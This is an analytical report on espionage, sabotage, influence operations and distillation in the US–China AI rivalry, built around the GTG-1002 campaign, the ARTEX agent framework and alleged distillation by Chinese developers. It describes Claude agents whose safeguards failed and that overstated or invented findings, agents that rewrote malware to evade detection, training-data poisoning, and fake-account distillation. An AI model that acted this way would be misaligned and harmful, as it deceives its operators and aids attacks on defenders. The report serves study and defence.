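# Espionage, sabotage and disinformation in the rivalry between AI-developing states

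## What is at stake, and how covert operations come to light

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading AI systems. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported that both countries see the contest as decisive for military, technological and economic power. Each therefore has reasons to steal from the other's AI programmes, slow them down and turn the public against them, and AI systems have become tools for all three. Most such work is covert, meaning that its sponsor intends to stay hidden or at least be able to deny involvement, so outsiders know only about the operations that somebody caught and chose to make public.

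### What a rival could attack

An AI programme needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled people. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how these inputs depend on one another when two rival states can each increase their own supply or degrade the other's. The model has no numbers, so it shows where a rival might interfere but not how much effect that would have. A rival could also target the finished AI model, the know-how behind it, and the public's willingness to have it built.

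A trained model consists of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who obtains the file containing them can run the model without paying to train it. The American research institute RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy takes computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent for about 750 words, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. A rival without the file can still reproduce some of the model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's outputs.

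Know-how can be more valuable than any single model, and it is harder to guard. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that better techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that steals a method, rather than one model's weights, can improve every model it trains afterwards, provided it has the chips, data and engineers. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. Anyone who had learned of this technique before its publication would have had no new model to run immediately, but would have got a better version of every language model they went on to train. Methods can also be so small that, according to experts at the team's workshop, an idea as important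 as the attention mechanism, the core of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

Training data is a more attractive target for sabotage than for theft. Developers often scrape it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND notes, so a rival can usually collect something similar. The same openness lets a rival poison the data by planting material that makes the resulting model misbehave. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research in which the number of poisoned samples needed stayed nearly constant however large the training set was. If that result holds up, making a training set larger does little to protect it.

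Data centres are hard to hide. Project Rainier, the Indiana site that serves the AI company Anthropic, draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Those attacks were open, but a state that wanted to stay hidden could interfere with cooling or power controls, or with parts before they arrive. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the American think tank IAPS, points out that AI data centres depend on some components made in China, which China could tamper with or withhold. Model weights, algorithms and training data sit in the same buildings, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* observes, so one break-in could allow both theft and sabotage.

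Skilled people are slow and expensive to train, but in Clancy and Naugle's model a country can recruit them from abroad instead. A country that poaches a rival's researcher gains that person's knowledge and deprives the rival of their labour. Suspicion might do some of the same damage. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* notes that many researchers from China work in American laboratories, and if distrust drove them out, the United States would lose people it cannot quickly replace.

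Public consent matters because data centres need permits, power lines and water, and local opponents can hold these up. A rival can amplify existing resentment without stealing or breaking anything. The tactic probably works better against the United States than against China. The Freedom Frequency cites a Stanford survey in which 84 percent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share.

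### Terms and hard cases

Espionage is the secret taking of information that its owner wants to keep private. If a researcher describes an unpublished training method to a stranger at a party, the researcher has leaked it. The stranger has committed espionage only if somebody sent him to draw it out, and the laboratory may never know whether anyone did.

Sabotage is deliberate damage to a rival's work, here to its AI research, models, computing or construction. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a forecast that delivery times for Chinese-made generators and other parts will "lengthen mysteriously" as China diverts them to its own data centres. A late generator holds up construction just as a broken one does, but it is sabotage only if someone delayed it in order to do harm. That is hard to establish from outside, because a deliberate delay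 looks much like an ordinary shortage. The same access can also be used for both spying and sabotage. Shah and Feldman (2026) describe American and Chinese companies leasing space in the same data centres, where an intruder could plant a spying device or alter the hardware.

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shift opinion or behaviour, usually by actors who hide who they are. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, includes some covert activity in the definition. Neither definition requires the content to be false. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes probably fake accounts on the social network X that presented themselves as American and posted links to genuine news stories about data centres and the price of power. (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.) This was an influence operation, but sharing the genuine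 stories was not disinformation.

In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) adds the term malinformation for true information shared to do harm. He says that much foreign reposting of American journalism doesn't qualify even as malinformation if the term requires some distortion. A state broadcaster that republishes a Reuters story under its own name isn't hiding anything.

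Disinformation is false content spread by someone who knows it is false and intends to mislead, so the same claim can be disinformation from one person and an honest mistake from another. Nimmo recounts how the musician Roger Waters called the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, fake, a false claim that the Russian and Syrian governments also spread. If Waters believed it, he was mistaken, whereas a government that knew it was false was spreading disinformation.

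AI can be the tool of an operation, its target, or both. In GTG-1002, a 2025 hacking campaign, the attackers left most of the work to an AI agent, a model that carries out chains of actions with software tools. AI is the target when an engineer steals a laboratory's designs. It was both in the operations that OpenAI caught, where the operators used ChatGPT to write complaints about American AI.

### Where the evidence comes from

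Many of the recent cases come from threat reports, in which an AI company or a platform describes misuse that it found and stopped. The company has evidence that nobody else has. OpenAI, for example, could read the operators' prompts and even the internal work reports they asked ChatGPT to polish. But outsiders cannot check the company's interpretation of that material, and the company sees only what happens on its own product. OpenAI says that China's strategy for such operations emphasises running Chinese models on the operators' own machines, which would leave no prompts for an American company to find.

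OpenAI also has a stake in the matter. It introduces its findings with its mission of building "democratic AI" and calls AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership, and the campaigns it describes attacked the company and the data centres it relies on. But it reported that the campaigns reached almost nobody, and a company trying to frighten people would be unlikely to invent that finding.

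When a platform takes down a network, it asserts that the accounts worked together and hid who ran them. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines and said it had acted on their behaviour, not on what they posted. François (2019) cites the case in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* and complains that such enforcement remains opaque across the industry. A takedown alone provides little evidence of who gave the orders. Platforms under pressure from regulators also want to look vigilant.

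Prosecutors can obtain private records. The 2018 American indictment of Russian military intelligence officers quotes WikiLeaks offering to publish the emails the officers had stolen from the Democratic Party. Still, governments choose whom to charge, an indictment is only an accusation, and defendants who stay abroad may never face the trial that would test it.

Leaked documents show what an organisation says internally or to its customers, which may be a sales pitch. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) discuss documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that claimed to have built AI into its systems for large-scale influence campaigns. They treat the documents as evidence of ambition because they had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign that matched the claims.

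Government statements, including sanctions notices, may rest on intelligence that no company holds and the public seldom sees. Governments also have foreign policy reasons for naming one rival and staying quiet about another. Cases are best supported when several kinds of source agree. One example is Doppelgänger, a network of websites imitating real news outlets. Meta and the US Treasury both linked it to Russian companies, and the Justice Department set out details in an affidavit. These sources may have shared information, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent sources.

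Independent researchers fill some gaps, but they can have ties to the platforms. Nimmo disclosed that he had received data from Facebook for his research, and that Google, Facebook and Twitter gave money to Brookings, which published his paper.

Nearly all of these publishers are American, which skews the record. American companies have little commercial reason to expose their own government, and American prosecutors have even less reason to. Nimmo's list of state-sponsored operations includes one against critics of hard-line Western policy on Iran, run by a group that the United States funded until 2019. Such cases are rare in this literature, but that is weak evidence about what the United States and its allies do, because the people best placed to find such operations are mostly looking elsewhere.

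### Attribution

Attribution is the judgement of who was behind an operation, given with a stated degree of confidence. It goes in steps, from the accounts to a country, then to an organisation, and then to whoever gave the order, with confidence usually falling along the way.

In one case, OpenAI investigated a group of accounts whose users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and hid their location. They asked for risk assessments of protests and petitioners in terms typical of China's public security system, and one of them called his social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese expression for accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI concluded that the group "likely" came from China and was likely supporting activity in line with the Communist Party's interests. It could not establish which institution the users worked for. It also found that one linked account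 had shared images from an earlier Chinese operation, but said this was too little to prove a connection.

An impostor could fake any one of these clues, so investigators want several. Contractors make attribution harder, because evidence against a contractor does not by itself show what the client ordered. OpenAI traced its other group to what was probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Attribution can also be slow. In September 2014 a set of Twitter accounts spread a hoax about a chemical disaster in Louisiana. According to François, the platforms and the American government took years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" in St Petersburg, had run them.

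### Describing an operation and grading its spread

François's framework separates an operation into actor, behaviour and content. The actor is whoever knowingly runs the deception. Behaviour covers the techniques that make a few people look like many, such as automated accounts or paid engagement. Content is what the posts contain. Any user can judge content, but platforms see far more of the actors and their behaviour than anyone else does, which François thinks is partly why regulators concentrate on content. In the case of the genuine news stories, the articles would pass a fact-check, and the objection is to the actor and the behaviour.

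Later writers have added letters to the scheme. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* adds distribution, and Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* adds degree and effect.

The effect of a disinformation operation is difficult to measure. News outlets reported that up to 126 million Americans could have seen the Internet Research Agency's posts on Facebook, but that figure doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Nimmo argues that investigators cannot measure changes of opinion while an operation is running, but can observe whether its message spreads from one community to the next. His Breakout Scale grades that spread.

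| Category | How far the message has got | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, and only the community where it started | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017: 15,000 tweets in minutes, and silence within a couple of hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading on any | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
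| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the mainstream press covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media | An invented Iranian story about Qatar and the World Cup, which Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or leading politicians | Donald Trump's 2016 claim that Google hid bad news about Hillary Clinton, which the Russian outlet Sputnik had amplified |
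| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The theft and release of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which senior officials resigned |

An operation's grade applies to one moment and can later rise or fall. It also describes the operation's potential. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns, which puts the operation in Category Six, although fewer than a dozen people attended one rally and about 60 attended the other. OpenAI put its 2026 finding in Category One.

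The scale misses operations that never try to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* quotes Anthropic, which had found fake personas run with its model Claude, as admitting that the scale does not capture campaigns built on relationships and a place in a community. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) sets a much stricter test, which counts as influence only a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened anyway. That is surely the right test, but hardly anyone who exposes these operations has the data to apply it.

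### The race in autumn 2026

Western estimates in autumn 2026 put the United States ahead. Volz and Metz estimated that its leading models were around six months ahead, while The Freedom Frequency put the lead at six to nine months and said the United States had about seven times China's computing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model scored 65 points on a widely used index and the best Chinese one 47, and suggested that chip controls and new defences against distillation could widen the gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the previous year had consistently shown Chinese models behind, while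 Americans kept describing China as catching up.

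## Espionage by AI agents: GTG-1002 and after

Breaking into a well-defended company or ministry usually takes a team of skilled hackers, and every state has a limited number of them. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, to do most of such a team's work. The company spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts it found and notified targeted organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic said in a shorter announcement that it had high confidence in this attribution.

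The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed successful intrusions at only "a handful". Some accounts overstate the number of breaches. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* wrongly says Anthropic claimed 30 or more.

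### What Claude did and what people decided

The hackers had built a software framework around Claude. A person entered a target, and the framework assigned tasks to several copies of Claude, kept track of what they found and moved the attack from one stage to the next. At certain points it waited for a person's approval.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Which organisations to attack |
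| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | The general direction |
| Finding a way in | Looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Whether to go ahead with the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them on particularly sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take away |
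| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Probably, which other teams would inherit the access |

Anthropic reports that finding and exploiting one weakness took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. It also reports that emptying one database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. In both examples the operator supplied at most a seventh of the working time, so one person could plausibly run several break-ins at once.

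Anthropic's best-known claim is that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The full report applies this figure to "tactical" work, meaning the execution of the attack, while the company's announcement applies it to the whole campaign. Anthropic says it inferred the figure from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, but doesn't show the calculation. The figure also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and that people did it. He estimated that the campaign would have needed about ten people without AI. His estimate is probably a better guide than the percentage to what the hackers gained.

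Anthropic estimated in its announcement that humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The announcement originally said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. Some of the credentials it reported obtaining didn't work, and some of the discoveries it reported as critical were public information. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle looks fairly modest, though, because checking a false report takes an operator some minutes, and a spy with 30 targets can tolerate many false reports if a few are true.

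### Doubts about the report

Security companies that expose a hacking campaign usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools and computers. Other organisations can then search their own systems for these traces. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that Anthropic published none, so defenders could not tell whether GTG-1002 had attacked them too. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the techniques were all standard and defenders could already detect them.

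Others suspected that Anthropic's report was advertising. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the affair "a marketing stunt", and The Stack quotes a consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic does gain from a story in which its product does the work of ten hackers, and it ends the report by urging security teams to use AI for defence. But the report is less flattering than most advertising, because Anthropic also had to admit that its safeguards failed for a while and that Claude invented results.

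Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has agreements. This helps those organisations but leaves everyone else unable to check Anthropic's account. Beaumont's point about standard techniques is a weaker objection, because Anthropic itself had said that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and claimed that the new element was an AI agent operating them.

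Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cyber agency CISA, made what seems to be the best objection. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools would have done just as well. Hackers automated their scanning long before language models existed, so a count of what Claude did doesn't show how much the hackers would have managed without it.

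The attribution was also thinly supported. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article, noted that Anthropic had not disclosed how it identified the hackers. Klein later told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that the targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. He added that the hackers mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday, and said there was more he could not share. The overlaps would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine them, but the office hours are weak evidence because private contractors keep them too.

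Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese spies would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted the publicity as a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that they wanted a good tool and accepted the risk. Chinese-speaking hackers were still using Claude in 2026, when it was widely known that Anthropic was watching.

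On 14 November 2025 Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report. He objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking. He did not rebut any specific claim, but he and the Western critics agreed on the lack of published evidence.

### From one group to many

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It describes influence operations, the copying of Claude by distillation, and hacking by spies, criminals and one political activist. Many of the hackers had their own versions of the GTG-1002 arrangement.

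The largest spying case concerns a Russian-speaking group, GTG-20006, whose methods and targets Anthropic found consistent with Russian state espionage and with public reporting on a known group, Midnight Blizzard. It was mainly interested in Ukraine and military drones. It stole mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it was no longer detected. Defenders have long slowed attackers by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the attackers to spend time and money on new ones. This defence becomes much weaker if agents can rebuild the tools.

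CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says that the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. In Anthropic's report, that figure covers all the organisations that appeared in the group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations, including some that the group may never have entered. Even as a count of targets, it looks low, because the report also describes scans of more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies.

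Another group, GTG-10007, targeted about 50 organisations. Anthropic thinks its Chinese-speaking operators probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. Their agents searched around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and found more than a dozen possible ones in one month. Thirteen more agents collected material on a schedule from American military and government websites, among other places. That material was public, so collecting it wasn't strictly espionage. Anthropic says the wider collection still suited the priorities of a state intelligence service, but it names no sponsor. The operators concentrated their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. They could have been contractors, or students building a portfolio.

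The activist, a French speaker working alone, attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. GTG-1002, supposedly a state operation, got into a handful of 30. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack, one of the clues investigators used to rely on, no longer indicates who was behind it. This applies to Anthropic's own attributions as well.

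The next wave relied on ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents test a network's defences by attacking it. A Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026 for anyone to download, and it could run on any model, including Claude. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) reported in October that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used it in an attack through ConnectWise, a company whose software has access to its customers' Microsoft accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, the group tried to sign in at more than 2,250 organisations and in some cases gained privileged access within three hours. The security firm Huntress saw successful sign-ins at more than 300 organisations.

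Most of the attempts failed, and the successes came from credentials that Storm-0940 had already stolen from ConnectWise by unknown means. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports more than 151,000 failed logins and no successful ones in a related effort to guess passwords. The agents helped the group use its stolen credentials very quickly, but they don't seem to have been much good at finding new ones.

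ARTEX spread fast. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) described a criminal group that began using it in October. By late November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) listed six groups using it, including the Chinese group Salt Typhoon and the North Korean group Onyx Sleet. According to that report, they used the framework to speed up work they were already doing. An attacker's use of ARTEX is therefore weak evidence of which country, if any, the attacker worked for.

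In December American officials told the New York Times that hackers with ties to China had probably used ARTEX to breach several government agencies. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says the affected systems included sensitive CIA and FBI networks. According to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*, it was unclear how serious the breaches were, or whether they went beyond the opportunistic probing of earlier years. President Trump shrugged them off, saying "We spy on China, they spy on us," and adding that he thought America did it better.

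China's government has long accused the United States of hacking. Global Times' *China expresses strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition to US* (2025) reported that in August 2025 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered American accusations by calling the United States the world's largest "hacking empire" and pointing to PRISM, the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed. In October the Ministry of State Security made a more specific charge, accusing the American National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center (Fortune, 2025). The ministry said that in 2022 the agency had stolen information from employees' phones through a flaw in an unnamed foreign brand's messaging service, and that damage to the centre's facilities could have disrupted communications, finance and power. Neither accusation concerns an AI laboratory or the use of AI agents.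 Both are weak evidence for the same reason as much of the American material, because the accuser is a rival government that holds most of the proof.

### Cost, speed and the number of targets

The security company CrowdStrike has published unusually detailed figures on one Chinese group, Vapor Panda, which began using ARTEX on 17 October 2026. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over the following 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got inside nine of them, under 5 percent. That is still a lot of intrusions for 11 days, and a low success rate matters little when each attempt takes little effort.

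Each attempt is probably cheap. In one intrusion the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. At RAND's estimate of under half a cent for about 750 words, or roughly 1,000 tokens, this would have cost less than $7,000, though the agents ran mostly on the Chinese model DeepSeek, whose actual price may have been quite different. Some attackers pay nothing. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, who were presumably charged for the usage.

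On speed, Help Net Security also describes a smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky investigated. The hackers first broke in by hand, spent a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they had installed an AI agent, they controlled the network's administrator accounts within three to four days. These figures come with no comparison to similar hackers working without AI, so Easterly's objection still holds.

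People still play a large part in these attacks. Vapor Panda's operator stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a Chinese-speaking hacker who had set up DeepSeek to choose and attack targets by itself, and found that the confirmed damage came from what he did manually. Anthropic says several of the most serious break-ins in its September report came from operations in which a person directed every step. So far AI agents have mainly increased the number of attacks a group can run, and there is less evidence that they can break into systems that skilled hackers could not.

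The larger number of targets may matter most for the AI race. Anthropic argues that cheaper attacks make it worthwhile to go after targets that would once have been too marginal. A leading laboratory was always worth a skilled team's time, but its small suppliers, the firms that test its models and the people who advise governments on AI may not have been. They are also likely to have weaker defences.

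### Were AI developers among the targets?

No public account of these cases establishes that a state's AI agents took model weights or unpublished training methods from a leading AI developer. GTG-1002 might have tried, since it used Claude to search one technology company's databases for proprietary information, but Anthropic didn't name the company or say what it makes. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda both attacked semiconductor companies, which are part of the AI supply chain but have many other secrets.

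Hacking in general provides better evidence of interest in AI research. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* cites Google research from September 2026 that found Chinese hackers targeting proprietary AI research and models. They targeted AI laboratories as well as organisations that use AI in government, the military, healthcare and the media. The magazine also describes a China-aligned group that has tried since at least April 2025 to steal the passwords of AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms.

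CrowdStrike (2026) goes further and says that Chinese groups steal technology to fuel Beijing's AI ambitions. It found that five of them targeted technology firms more than any other industry. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* adds that one tried to guess passwords at more than 340 mostly American organisations. These numbers don't establish the motive, because breaching a technology firm can also give attackers access to its customers, as it did with ConnectWise. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest, since it sells protection against such attacks.

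The Russian group described in Anthropic's September report stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. This is a fairly clear example of suspected state espionage against an AI product, although the product was a weapon component rather than a frontier model.

The most direct attempt to reach a frontier model came from criminals. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that had previously attacked hotel booking and financial companies, stole access keys from an AI vendor and then attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. It wanted an unreleased version of Claude. Anthropic says that the group tried more than a dozen routes and that all of them failed. A state could also mount such a campaign and would have more patience than a criminal group.

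## Copying models by distillation

Distillation lets a developer learn a lot from a rival's model without breaking into the rival's systems. American companies and agencies say Chinese developers have done this on an enormous scale since at least late 2024. Distillation is normal practice, as China's government says, but it doesn't normally involve the fake accounts that the Chinese developers allegedly used.

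### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the "teacher" and the weaker one the "student". The student's developer assembles prompts, such as programming problems or questions from real users, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with as much of the teacher's reasoning as it can get. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This "chain of thought" is valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. The developer then discards the bad examples and trains the student on the rest, adjusting its weights so that the teacher's response to each prompt becomes more probable, token by token. After enough examples, the student tends to handle new problems of the same kind in the teacher's way.

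The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at problems, and reinforcement learning then makes highly graded behaviour more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in this way.

Distillation works best for particular skills. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, says the process cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The student model still needs pretraining, the expensive first stage that builds its basic abilities. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly expects barriers to distillation to slow the refinement of existing models,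 and limits on computing to slow the pretraining of new flagships.

Safeguards don't transfer to the student model, according to Anthropic's September 2026 report. The company adds that a student can gain abilities useful for biological or cyber attacks even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible because better general reasoning helps with almost every task, but Anthropic published no data to support it. The student's developer can add its own safeguards. DeepSeek seems to have wanted safeguards on political topics, since it allegedly had Claude write politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders.

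Distillation is uncontroversial when the teacher model's owner consents. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost customers less. Outsiders need the owner's permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' outputs to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

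### The accusations

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. In February 2026, OpenAI told members of the House China committee that it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models (Defense One, 2026). Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

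Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers. It counts exchanges, each consisting of a request and Claude's response.

| Developer and its models | February 2026 account | September 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
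| Zhipu, also called Z.AI (GLM) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |

The February campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. The September totals cover periods of different lengths, so comparing them directly can be misleading. DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's.

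Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators dated 10 June, which put the campaign at more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one covered by the September figure, so the two figures shouldn't be added. For both to be right, the campaign would have had to speed up to an average of at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July. Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million.

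Many of the exchanges probably never became training examples. Zhipu used most of the ones Anthropic counted over ten days in June to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its software for developing models. Anthropic says Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training.

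DeepSeek allegedly relayed requests in the same way. If Anthropic's account is right, the laboratories copying its model were also sending the American company Chinese and Russian secrets of intelligence value. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thinks probably had ties to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to study one person's movements. Requests that came through DeepSeek contained working credentials for a Russian government database.

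Some developers may have obtained Claude's answers second-hand. SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from services that resold access to Claude. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reselling service. The service offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to collect conversations for training. This inference is reasonable but weaker than direct evidence that MiniMax used the conversations.

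The American government made its own accusation on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.AI and StepFun. It lists the American models each allegedly copied, including OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok.

Parts of these lists are hard to accept as written. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so DeepSeek could have used it for a later version of V3 but not for the original R1. The agencies also say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report describes only one attempt to distill Fable, which Zhipu made and then abandoned. The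 agencies may have information that Anthropic left out, but readers can't tell whether they do.

### What 151 million exchanges amount to

If an average exchange contains 1,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges contain 151 billion. That would equal about 1 percent of a large model's training set, if the set holds 15 trillion tokens. The true figure could be well above that, since a long programming session can run to many thousands of tokens, or well below it, since Alibaba would not have kept everything.

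Copied exchanges can matter even at 1 percent of a training set. Most of the set is ordinary text, which teaches a model language and facts, while the copied exchanges teach it to apply that knowledge to hard problems. This can take surprisingly few examples. In a November 2024 paper that Reuters reviewed, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train a large Qwen model. Even at 10,000 tokens per example, the set would be less than a thousandth of 1 percent of 15 trillion tokens. Alibaba allegedly collected about 14,000 times as many exchanges.

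A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. Once the American model has solved a hard problem, the Chinese team can use the solution to train every later model. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Grades from the American model are even shorter than solutions, since a score of a few tokens can guide what the model being trained learns from a long attempt.

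So the amount of copied data is a poor measure of its value. A better measure would be how much worse the student model performs without that data, but only the student's developer can run that test.

### Tracing accounts to laboratories

A single prompt seldom reveals distillation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any business might send. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the American advisory, such as use around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits at once. At the peak of Alibaba's alleged campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly one every 100 seconds per account,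 day and night.
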